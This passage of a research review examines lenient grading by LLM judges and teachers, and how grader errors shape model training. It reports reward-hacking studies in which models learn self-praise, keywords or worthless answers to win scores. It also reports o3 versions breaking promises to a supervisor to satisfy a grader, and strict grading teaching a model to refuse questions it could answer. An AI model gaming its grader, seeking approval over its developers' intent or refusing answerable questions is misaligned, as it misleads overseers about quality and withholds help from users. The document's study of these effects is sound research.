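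*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) found that two of three models graded more harshly after the start of a batch, the opposite of upward drift. When Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro scored how relevant passages were to a search, their batched scores were typically far below the ones they gave to single passages, except at the very front of the batch. GPT-4o's batched scores stayed close to its single ones.

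Even a mark from an earlier session can affect a new grade if the prompt includes it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and a randomly chosen failing score as its earlier mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

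The earlier scores in the experiment were all failing, so it can't show whether a high score would raise the next one. Even if it would, scores wouldn't necessarily keep rising. Suppose every essay deserves a 6, and each score is 80% what the essay deserves and 20% the previous score. If the first essay gets a 9 by mistake, the next three get about 6.6, 6.1 and 6.0. Even if the grader also added half a point to every score, the scores would settle at about 6.6. They would rise throughout a session only if the grader based each one almost entirely on the previous one.

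### Changes under the same name

Most people use a model through a company that hosts it, and the company can change the model or the software around it without changing the name.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 189 hosted models from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. They flagged a change when these probabilities shifted much more than usual from one day to the next.

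They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the hosted models, a rate of 0.86 per model per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. None affected the 19 models that OpenAI hosted. They asked several providers about the earlier changes. None confirmed one, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

This method can detect that something changed but not whether grades moved. For example, new server software could shift the probabilities slightly without changing any essay's mark. There is also no obvious reason why such changes would favour leniency, so they are more likely to cause occasional jumps in either direction than a steady rise.

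### New versions

Changes between versions are easier to measure because both versions can grade the same work. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the Brazilian practice essays, and Zhang and Yang compared five pairs on research proposals. In the table, a plus sign means the second model was more lenient. Sunkavalli's changes are in points out of 1,000, and Zhang and Yang's are in standard deviations (SD) of the models' scores.

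| Change of grader | Work | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Essays | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | −133 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | −19 points |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | Essays | +125 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | Essays | −71 points |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Proposals | +0.33 SD |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Proposals | −0.11 SD (could be chance) |
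| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Proposals | +0.45 SD |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Proposals | −0.73 SD |
| DeepSeek flash to pro | Proposals | +0.42 SD |

Five changes made grading more lenient and five made it stricter. Over two updates, Claude Sonnet became more lenient once and stricter once. The five changes from Sunkavalli average −11 points, so they show no common upward direction, though each was too large to be explained by chance.

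The ten pairs aren't a representative sample of updates. DeepSeek's pro model is in a different tier from flash, and Llama 4 is a new generation, not a minor revision. Sunkavalli used hosted models, so some of the shifts may come from the hosting software, whereas Zhang and Yang fixed the exact weights of the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. The results still contradict the idea that new versions always become more lenient, or always stricter.

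Greater leniency can also be an improvement. The older Qwen model scored sound proposals too low, and the newer one separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better. But newer versions don't always grade more accurately. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain in accuracy between consecutive releases of the MiniMax models.

An average can also hide changes in the grading standard. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals but more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. These shifts partly cancelled out, so the average barely moved.

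### Why old work has to be regraded

Suppose a school has Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark one year's essays and Sonnet 4.6 the next year's, and the students write equally well in both years. The average mark would fall by about 133 points, which Sunkavalli puts at 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks. If the marks follow a bell curve with that spread and half the students passed in the first year, only about 23% would pass in the second. The school might wrongly blame its teachers for the drop. A school that moved from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite would see a rise of 125 points and might wrongly credit its teachers.

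The same problem affects companies that track a chatbot's quality over time. Suppose its answers average 70 out of 100 in January and 76 in June, but the company switched to a new grader in between. The six-point rise could come from better answers, a more lenient grader or both. The company can only tell by having the new grader regrade January's answers. If they now average 75, five of the points come from the grader and one from better answers.

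*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a real change of this kind by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores rose by roughly 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, for both chatbot answers and summaries. A team that didn't know about the switch could easily have mistaken the increase for progress.

Li also shows how a dashboard can report drift when nothing has changed. A common method compares the grader with human marks after every new score and raises an alarm when the recent difference is significant at the 5% level. Each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, and in Li's simulations, 75% of sequences without any change triggered one.

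On a leaderboard, a change of grader can also affect who wins. If older entries keep their scores after a shift in scores as large as the one from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, a new entry has to be 133 points better than an old one to tie with it. Subtracting a constant from the old scores may not be enough, because graders also rank entries differently. When Zhang and Yang replaced Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, about 12 percentage points more than when the same version graded everything twice.

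Exam organisers have long dealt with this problem by having examiners re-mark some answers from an earlier session. Donoghue and Sgammato call this trend scoring in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Model graders make it cheaper, and an anchor set of work with trusted scores can serve the same purpose, as long as the old grader's scores for that work are on record.

### Developers who choose their own grader

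Cornell's students raised average grades by moving to leniently graded courses. Developers who choose the grader for their own systems could raise published AI scores in much the same way, by choosing lenient ones.

A developer could pick a lenient grader and still report a respectable correlation with human marks, because correlation doesn't measure leniency. Among Sunkavalli's twelve graders, the standard deviation of leniency was 64 points. If leniency follows a bell curve, the most lenient of three randomly chosen graders should be about 54 points more lenient than average.

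A developer can also change how leniently a model grades by adjusting its instructions. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall mark instead of five separate ones, some models' severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks. A shorter prompt also made several of the peer-review models much more lenient.

Choosing a lenient grader raises scores only once. For scores to keep rising, developers would have to switch when a new grader raised their scores and keep the old one when it didn't. Scores could then rise even if new versions didn't become more lenient on average. Suppose one grader went through five changes as large as Sunkavalli's. A developer who accepted all of them would end up 53 points lower, while one who accepted only the increases would end up 170 points higher.

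The rise would probably slow, since the more lenient the current grader is, the less likely a new one is to be even more lenient. Providers also withdraw old models, which can force a developer to accept a stricter replacement. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off his access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English essays. Developers also gain less from leniency on a shared leaderboard, where a lenient grader raises competitors' scores too.

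At Cornell, researchers had enrolment records and could see students move towards lenient courses, but none of the experiments on model graders described here recorded which graders developers tried, which they rejected and why. The experiments show that selecting lenient graders could raise scores, but the claim that developers do this rests on an argument from incentives. A switch to a more lenient grader isn't proof of a bad motive either, because the new grader may also be more accurate, as Qwen 3.6 was on the proposals.

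Testing whether developers choose graders for leniency would require a record of every grader they considered, with each grader's scores on the developer's own system and on a fixed set of unrelated work with trusted marks. Developers who choose for accuracy should adopt graders that match the trusted marks better than the ones they reject, while those who choose for leniency should often reject equally accurate graders that score their own system lower. Repeating the comparison over several years would show whether the gap between their published scores and those from an unchanged grader keeps growing. The gap could also grow because a developer trains its system against the chosen grader and the system learns to exploit that grader's weaknesses.

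## What does lenient grading do to measurement and to those who are graded?

Lenient grading usually makes good and bad work harder to tell apart. Its effect on those who are graded depends on which work gets the extra marks. Students who spend a year with generally lenient teachers learn slightly less and later earn slightly less, but weak students are more likely to finish high school if their teachers rarely fail anyone. Adding the same bonus to every answer's score does not affect a model in training. The model gets worse when the grader scores particular kinds of bad answers too highly, because training makes those answers more common.

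### What a high pass rate hides

The formula for the observed pass rate can be rearranged to show how leniency affects comparisons between systems. If T is the grader's true-pass rate, F its false-pass rate and g the share of a system's answers that are right, then

$$\text{observed pass rate}=F+(T-F)\,g.$$

Even a system that is always wrong therefore gets a pass rate of F. The multiplier T − F determines how much of a real difference between two systems shows up in their pass rates. The table applies the formula to two systems, one that is right 50% of the time and one that is right 60%.

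| Grader | Pass rate of the 50% system | Pass rate of the 60% system | Lead of the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.95, F = 0.05 | 50% | 59% | 9 points |
| T = 0.95, F = 0.60 | 77.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |
| T = 0.95, F = 0.75 for the worse system and 0.60 for the better one | 85% | 81% | −4 points |

The smaller lead in the second row is harder to distinguish from chance. If the systems answer separate sets of questions, a researcher needs about 480 answers from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point lead at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 3.5-point lead takes about 2,100 answers from each.

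The better system still scores higher in the second row because the grader treats both systems' mistakes alike. In the third row, the worse system writes more persuasively, so the grader passes more of its wrong answers and ranks it first.

Leniency can also exaggerate progress, because stronger systems' mistakes may be more plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect graders in training, cites a grader whose false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the systems it checked got stronger. If those rates applied to the two systems in the table, their measured pass rates would be about 64% and 90%, and a real difference of 10 points would look like 27.

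School grades can be just as hard to interpret. *High Grading Standards Improve Student Performance* (Figlio and Lucas, 2004) compared grades in a Florida school district with scores on a state test whose five levels correspond to the letter grades. Among students who got A's from tougher-than-average teachers, 65% scored in the top two levels and 5% in the bottom two. Among those who got A's from easier teachers, 28% scored in the top two levels and 32% in the bottom two.

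### Do students learn less from lenient teachers?

An easy A gives students less reason to study. *Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?* (Babcock, 2010) tested this with course evaluations from twelve academic quarters at the University of California, San Diego. It compared classes in the same course with the same instructor, and estimated that students would study about 50% less when the class's average expected grade was an A than when it was a C. The class's average seemed to matter more than the grade a student personally expected. The true effect may be larger, because students who study more also expect better grades, which partly offsets the effect in the data.

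An A and a C are two grade points apart, though, and American college grades rose by only about 0.4 points between the 1960s and the 2000s. If the effect on study time is proportional to the change in grades, that rise would have reduced study time by about 10%. Study time fell by almost half, so easier grading can explain only part of the decline.

Figlio and Lucas followed nearly all third- to fifth-grade students in the Florida district during the late 1990s. They classed a teacher as tough if students' grades were low compared with their state test scores. They then used a separate national test to compare each student's progress under different teachers. Moving from a lenient teacher to a tough one was associated with more than half a year of extra progress in reading and mathematics.

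Parents may have contributed to this. In a survey of families with two children in the district's schools, parents spent about 60% more time helping with homework for a child whose teacher was tougher than 75% of teachers than for a sibling whose teacher was tougher than only 25%. Tough teachers assigned only about 10% more homework, so low grades may have prompted the extra help.

But the half-year estimate is probably too high. A good teacher raises test scores, which makes the students' grades look low by comparison and the teacher look tough. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a version of the Florida measure with data from Los Angeles and Maryland. Its correlation with a standard estimate of how much teachers raise test scores was 0.76 in Los Angeles and 0.67 in Maryland, so part of the apparent benefit of tough grading may come from good teaching.

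*Easy A's, Less Pay* measures leniency differently. The researchers predicted each student's grade from current and earlier test scores, earlier grades and other information. They counted a teacher as generally lenient if the actual grades tended to exceed these predictions. They measured a second kind of leniency, the tendency to pass students who would otherwise have failed. Their data covered 868,217 high school students in Los Angeles and linked Maryland students to later college and earnings records.

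The table shows the estimated effect of spending one year with mathematics and English teachers whose combined leniency was one standard deviation higher. The estimates hold the other kind of leniency and the teachers' measured quality constant.

| Outcome | General leniency | Leniency at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score a year later, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations | No clear effect |
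| High school graduation, Los Angeles | −0.8 points | +0.5 points |
| High school graduation, Maryland | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| College enrolment a year after high school, Maryland | −0.6 points | No clear effect |

General leniency also lowered earnings by about $56 to $145 a year during the first six years after students were due to finish high school. Denning and colleagues estimate that one generally lenient teacher costs a year's students $213,872 in the present value of their lifetime earnings, or about $2,300 for each of about 92 students. This estimate assumes that the percentage loss in those early years continues for a whole career, which the data can't yet show.

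### When leniency helps students

Passing a student who would otherwise fail has a different effect from turning a B into an A, because the student gets credit for the course and may avoid repeating a year. In Los Angeles, leniency at the pass mark reduced the share of students who repeated a year by 1.2 percentage points, from about 11%. Students with weak grades before high school benefited most, in avoiding a repeated year and in graduating.

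The longer-term results are mixed. Former students of these teachers earned slightly more for the first three years after high school, but after that the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the advantage lasted. More of them enrolled in two-year degree programmes, and fewer completed a four-year degree. The Los Angeles estimates also depend on separating general leniency from leniency at the pass mark, and the two were closely correlated there (0.86).

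College students may also be more likely to graduate when grading is easier. *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?* (Denning, Eide and colleagues, 2022) compared national surveys of students due to finish high school in 1992 and 2004. The share of college entrants who graduated within eight years of their expected high school graduation rose from 48.7% to 52.5%. Changes in first-year grades statistically accounted for 95% of the increase, while students' preparation and colleges' resources explained little.

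That breakdown doesn't prove that easier grading caused the increase, because students with better grades may also have learned more. The researchers looked at a public liberal arts college where two required science courses had reused identical final exams. According to *Lower Bars, Higher College GPAs* (2022), their account for general readers, students who started a year later got course grades 0.053 points higher for the same exam score, so grading had clearly become easier in those courses. Many colleges require at least a 2.0 (C) average to stay enrolled, so a small increase could keep some students from having to leave.

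Stricter grading can help students learn while making some of them less likely to graduate. In *The Impact of Grading Standards on Student Achievement*, Betts and Grogger used a national survey of high school students and found that higher standards raised test scores at every level, most of all near the top, but reduced graduation among Black and Hispanic students. Another researcher, Gershenson, told LA School Report that his team had found no group of students harmed by tougher grading. But *Easy A's, Less Pay* found that his team's measure of tough grading, like the Florida one, partly reflected good teaching.

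### How a grader's scores train a model

Developers often use a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and the grader scores each. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. The adjustment to each answer depends on its advantage:

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

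If a grader adds the same bonus to every answer, the average rises by the same amount, so each answer's advantage over the average stays the same. This holds only if the scale has room for the bonus. When good answers already have the top score, only worse answers gain points, which narrows the gap between the two.

With pass/fail grading, each answer scores 1 or 0. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight.

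| Answers that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, even if half the answers were wrong. Suppose the model is right half the time on a question and its errors are random. The accurate grader from the first table then passes all eight answers in about 0.4% of groups, and the lenient one with F = 0.60 does so in about 13%.

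When only some answers pass, the average score is T for right answers and F for wrong ones. The difference T − F, which shrinks the measured gap between two systems, therefore also determines how strongly training favours right answers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a model should improve if T − F is positive, stay the same if it is zero and get worse if it is negative. The researchers confirmed this pattern by adding random grading errors while training a small model to write Python programs.

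In their theory, random errors only slow learning, and the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as with perfect scores, but developers can't train forever. Gupta and Joshi report that with a T − F of 0.3, final accuracy in these experiments was 16.0% when most errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes, compared with 20.8% without errors. False passes therefore did somewhat more damage at the same T − F.

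Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In another experiment in the review, researchers reversed the scores for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when it was trained with correct scores. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

### Generosity to particular answers

If the grader consistently passes confident answers, the model can get a higher score by sounding confident, whereas random errors don't reward any one habit. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and the grader passes the two most confident ones. Those two each get an advantage of +1.7 and the other six each get −0.6, so the model learns to sound more confident without becoming more accurate.

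Such errors can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi planted grading errors while training a model on simple arithmetic. When the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct grading. When it wrongly passed answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* concludes that neither the overall error rate nor T − F reliably predicts the outcome, because neither measures which answers benefit from the errors.

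In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a model grader. They trained a small Qwen model on medical questions and general instructions, scoring its answers with an ordinary grade plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer or using certain words. They recorded the ordinary grade separately as a rough measure of quality.

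In six of eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total score kept rising while the ordinary grade stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a medical test, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. In the other two combinations, the model didn't learn the rewarded habit, possibly because it rarely produced that habit by chance.

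A second model grader may miss the damage. When the model was trained on general instructions, adding the self-praise bonus lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 33.3 to 23.7. But the bonus raised its score on Arena-Hard, where another model compares answers, from 8.5 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the second grader also favored the habits the model had picked up.

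Models can also exploit a grader's existing weaknesses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with seven graders. Because the model almost never gave the worthless answers that some graders accept, they first taught it to do so occasionally. One kind of worthless answer then spread in 12 of 21 training runs on hard problems, but none spread in 12 runs on easy problems, where correct answers also pass and a false pass gets a smaller advantage.

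In all 12 runs, the worthless answer that spread first was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model gave it before training and how often the grader passed it. This was not always the answer the grader passed most often, so an audit of the grader alone can miss the weakness a model will exploit first. In three runs without the preparatory teaching, no worthless answer spread.

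The same problem can arise when developers adjust a model's instructions instead of training it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote a model's instructions to improve its grades. The program found that the grader favoured certain keywords, so it made the model begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The paper reports that the score rose although the added passage was meaningless.

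### Guessing and giving up

Easy grading can also teach a model to guess. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored half a point. The model should therefore answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. But at its normal setting, one model grader accepted 70–80% of all answers before training, so guessing usually scored higher than saying "I don't know".

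After training with that grader, a Llama model had learned to answer every question, and it gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. The grader also caused the model to memorise some wrong answers, but these rarely affected its answers to other questions. Habits of style, such as length, spread more easily. A grader that rewarded long answers made the model's answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

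Making the grader stricter caused a different problem, because the model stopped giving answers it knew. At its strictest setting, the grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that the Llama model gave in training about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions that had not appeared in training, the model then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it correctly answered about 95% of the questions it had refused.

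With a moderately strict copy of the grader, changing the verdicts on the 12 answers from all accepted to all rejected raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and the share of questions the model declined to answer both looked normal, so a developer who fixes leniency by raising the pass mark could create a new fault without noticing.

### Do models respond like students?

A student who is sure of an A can study less. GRPO doesn't reward a model for saving effort unless developers add such a reward, so lenient grading doesn't reduce its effort in the same way. If every answer passes, the model doesn't change. The model that learned to guess is the closest parallel to a complacent student, but it learned to guess because guessing earned more points than "I don't know".

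Students also adapt to whatever earns high marks, as Cornell's students did when they moved to leniently graded courses. But they have other reasons to learn, and their parents may step in when grades are low. During GRPO, a model changes mainly in response to the scores, so a grader's mistakes can shape it more directly than they shape a student.

Training may also lead a model to seek the grader's approval as a goal in itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A model that seeks its grader's approval normally behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the grader rewards that behavior. To distinguish these aims, the researchers created a conflict between what the grader rewards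 and what the developers intend.

They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies coding tasks where completing the task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the grader supposedly rewarded grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds.

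This comparison involves only two versions of one model, but a broader set of tests had similar results. In 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. The versions differed much less when the training documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive to any training documents.

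These experiments suggest another way for a model to exploit leniency, though they don't show that o3's graders were lenient. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the model had to produce a worthless answer before the grader could reward it. But a model that acts on its beliefs about its grader could start writing confident answers just from reading that graders tend to pass them.

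## Which remedies reduce leniency?

No remedy fixes every kind of leniency. Capping grades or correcting them against trusted scores can lower marks that are too high overall, and blinding stops information about the author from affecting marks. Making a grader better at telling good work from bad is harder. Training on marked work has improved this ability in some models, and worked examples may have improved it in others. Telling a model to be strict can make its grades useless.

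### Caps and target distributions

In autumn 2004, Wellesley College capped the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students at 3.33, a B-plus. A teacher with an unusually good class could write to the administration to justify a higher average. Economics and most science departments already graded below the cap, so Butcher and colleagues compared them with the departments that had to lower their grades.

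Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to that comparison group. The cap reduced the share of straight A's in these departments by 14 percentage points, from about 29%. Teachers mostly gave B's instead and did not give more grades of C-minus or below. The cap therefore also made grades less compressed at the top.

The wider spread also exposed differences between groups of students. Grades in the affected departments fell by 0.36 points for Black students and by 0.30 for those with the lowest verbal SAT scores. Compression may have hidden these gaps, in which case the college could now see who needed support. Butcher and colleagues also consider that the added pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse.

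Enrolment in the capped courses fell by just under a fifth, and the number of students majoring in the affected departments fell by about 30%. Enrolment in advanced courses, which had no cap, did not change at the time, so a general loss of interest in these subjects is unlikely to explain the declines. The share of students who would not recommend their teacher rose from about 5% to just over 7%.

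Caps are also hard for one college to maintain, because its students compete with graduates of more lenient colleges. By spring 2006, average grades in Wellesley's affected departments were slightly above the cap again. In *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy*, Shennan (2019) announced that the college would drop the cap that autumn. Princeton also repealed its policy of aiming for no more than 35% A's in each department, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Grading, Unbound*.

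Harvard's cap limits the number of A's instead of the average grade. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports that the faculty approved it in May 2026 by 458 votes to 201, to take effect in autumn 2027. Teachers may give A's to 20% of a class plus four more students, and any number of A-minuses. New England News Collaborative's *Harvard faculty votes to limit A's in undergrad courses* (2026) explains that the extra four give small seminars some flexibility. The cap works out to 60% of students in a class of 10 and 23% in a class of 150.

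Even so, some arts courses would have to change their grading drastically. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) found that all but two of 152 courses in theatre, music and visual arts from 2024–25 would have exceeded the cap. The Harvard Radcliffe Orchestra has more than 100 members, all chosen by audition, and its conductor is not comfortable ranking them against one another. In an orchestra of 100, at most 24 members could get A's, however well the others played. Courses can avoid the cap by switching to satisfactory/unsatisfactory grading, but the conductor thinks this would be fair only if every performance course did the same.

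Rinard, a philosophy professor who voted for the cap, plans to make students compete only for the difference between an A and an A-minus. Written exams will decide whether a student's grade is in the A range, which every student can reach. Difficult multiple-choice exams will then decide who in that range gets an A. Students can help one another prepare for the written exams without hurting their own chances of reaching the A range.

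A model can follow a target distribution of scores only if it can compare the works it is grading. In Rilke and Sliwka's experiments, GPT-5-mini largely ignored an instruction to divide executives evenly among five scores. It came close only when it read five job applications side by side.

Software can enforce the distribution instead by ranking the model's scores and assigning grades from the ranks. This always produces the right number of A's, but it can't separate works with the same score. It also hides changes in the whole group. If all of a chatbot's answers improve between January and June, the share that gets an A stays the same.

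### Blinding

Hiding authors' names, as many conferences do, can stop reviewers from favouring well-known authors. With a model grader, blinding depends on what the user puts in the prompt. The experiments on social cues suggest leaving out the author's name, university and career, and any remark that the user wrote or likes the work. The prompt should also omit what will happen to the author, earlier marks for the work and other reviewers' verdicts. Each piece of work needs a new session without stored memory, because the other texts in a batch can change its mark.

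Leaving a cue out is safer than telling the model to ignore it. Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, but its feedback still became more positive when users said they had written the text.

However, other people's verdicts are sometimes useful. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, reviewers' notes led graders to correct some mistakes. A user could record the grader's verdict before showing it a reviewer's note, then accept a change only if the grader finds new evidence in the work.

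A model may recognise an author even without a name. GPT-4o-mini identified who had written six of ten anonymous papers, and models can favour their own answers when the names are hidden, probably because of the style. Rewriting all the answers in one style might hide their origin, but it could also change their quality. Using a grader from a different model family is simpler, though that grader will have its own biases.

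*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) describes a way to measure such favouritism. It compares a grader's score for each model with the average score from the other graders, both with the models' names shown and with them hidden. The average leaves out the grader's own score because, with five graders, including it would make every deviation look 20% smaller. If a grader's extra score for its own work shrinks when the names are hidden, the names probably contributed to it.

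### Instructions to be strict

Some of Harvard's arts teachers are preparing for the cap by adopting stricter rubrics. The Harvard Crimson describes a physical theatre course that now gives more weight to a weekly writing assignment, attendance and punctuality. Low marks for these are easier to justify, but the teacher doesn't know how he will grade a brilliant performer who neglects them. A stricter rubric can lower grades partly by measuring things other than skill in performance.

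Strict instructions can fail much more badly with models. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked each exam, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The researchers considered a model unusable once its average error reached 8 points, about three times the average difference between the two human markers.

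The default prompt called for a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. A harsher version called for the minimum defensible score on any flawed task and included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The harsher version moved 14 of 17 open-weight models out of the usable range. Three practically stopped grading, and two of those gave students an average of 0.00 points.

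Calling the assistant "harsh" without the two rules about withholding credit changed the error by less than 2 points in the three models tested, so the harsh tone was not the main cause. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three stop grading. It contradicted the mark scheme, which required partial credit, and some models seemed to follow both instructions. In two sets of results that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions with a zero had a written explanation listing partial credit. This conflict cannot fully explain the problem, because removing the detailed mark breakdown made it worse.

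On a second exam, in machine learning, the strict prompt made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. With the default prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked this exam too generously, so extra severity helped some of them. On the first exam, the models had shown little leniency to correct, and the strict prompt made none of them more accurate.

Proprietary models handled the strict prompt better, but it didn't make them more accurate either. On the first exam, it raised GPT-5.5's average error from 2.4 to 4.4 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.5 to 5.2. A strict prompt shifts marks by an unknown amount, so a user has to compare the results with trusted marks to find out whether it helped.

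### Training on marked work

Habibullah and colleagues also trained five small open-weight models on about 3,900 answers from the two exams, using the human graders' marks. They used LoRA, which takes little compute because it trains only a small set of weights added to the model. They then tested the models on answers from students whose work was not in the training data.

| | Computer vision exam | Machine learning exam |
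|---|---|---|
| Average model error before training | 5.5 points | 8.0 points |
| Average model error after training | 1.9 points | 3.4 points |
| Average difference between the two human graders | 2.8 points | 5.2 points |

The last row slightly overstates the models' accuracy because it measures their error against the average of two human graders' marks, which is less noisy than one grader's mark. The researchers therefore also compared each model with each grader separately. In nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, the model agreed with the graders better than the graders agreed with each other.

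Training did more than shift every mark by the same amount. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly all the computer vision students similar marks, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the human marks. After training, its marks were spread almost as widely as the human ones, and its average error fell from 8.0 to 2.0 points. It could not have reached that error without distinguishing strong students from weak ones.

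Strict prompts also affected the models' accuracy much less after training. Before training, the harsh prompt had raised one Qwen model's error on the first exam from 4.1 to 23.8 points. After training, none of three strict prompts raised any model's error by more than 0.32 points on either exam.

Models trained on only one exam usually also improved on the other, but less. Both exams came from the same university, so other courses may need marked examples of their own. The training also teaches a model its human graders' standard, so if they mark too generously, the model probably will too.

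### Worked examples

Adding graded examples to the prompt takes fewer resources than training. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 335 charts that AI had edited at a user's request. Experts had rejected 172 of them because the edit was wrong or had damaged another part of the chart. The table shows how many of those 172 charts each of five models rejected with and without four examples in the prompt.

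| Grader | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 32.6% | 32.0% |

The two proprietary models improved considerably. Qwen and InternVL each improved by only six or seven charts, which could be due to chance. LLaVA-Critic-R1 did not improve, although its developers had trained it specifically to judge other models' answers. That training may have made it more lenient, since it accepted 72% of the edited charts, compared with 49% for the model it was built on.

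Wu and colleagues do not report how many good charts the models accepted when given examples, so the models may have become stricter without getting better at telling good charts from bad. Without examples, Gemini accepted 95% of the good charts. If its ability to tell good from bad stayed the same in log-odds, then when it rejected 84.3% of the bad charts, it would accept about 86% of the good ones. Its accuracy would still rise from 79% to about 85%, because it had been so lenient before. An acceptance rate above 86% would be evidence that the examples had also improved its judgment.

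Examples don't reliably cure compression, as the clinical ratings in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* showed.

### Correcting scores with an anchor set

An anchor set can correct a grader's marks as well as reveal drift. The user has the model grade the set, calculates how much higher its marks average than the trusted ones, and subtracts that difference from all its other marks.

Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian practice essays, using up to 100 as anchors and 400 others to measure the result. The models' typical error (root mean square) fell from 191 points out of 1,000 to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 anchors, and the error was still large with 100.

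Subtracting a constant can't correct compression, but linear equating can. It also adjusts the spread of the model's marks to match the trusted ones:

$$\text{corrected mark}=\text{trusted mean}+\frac{\text{trusted SD}}{\text{model's SD}}\times(\text{model's mark}-\text{model's mean}).$$

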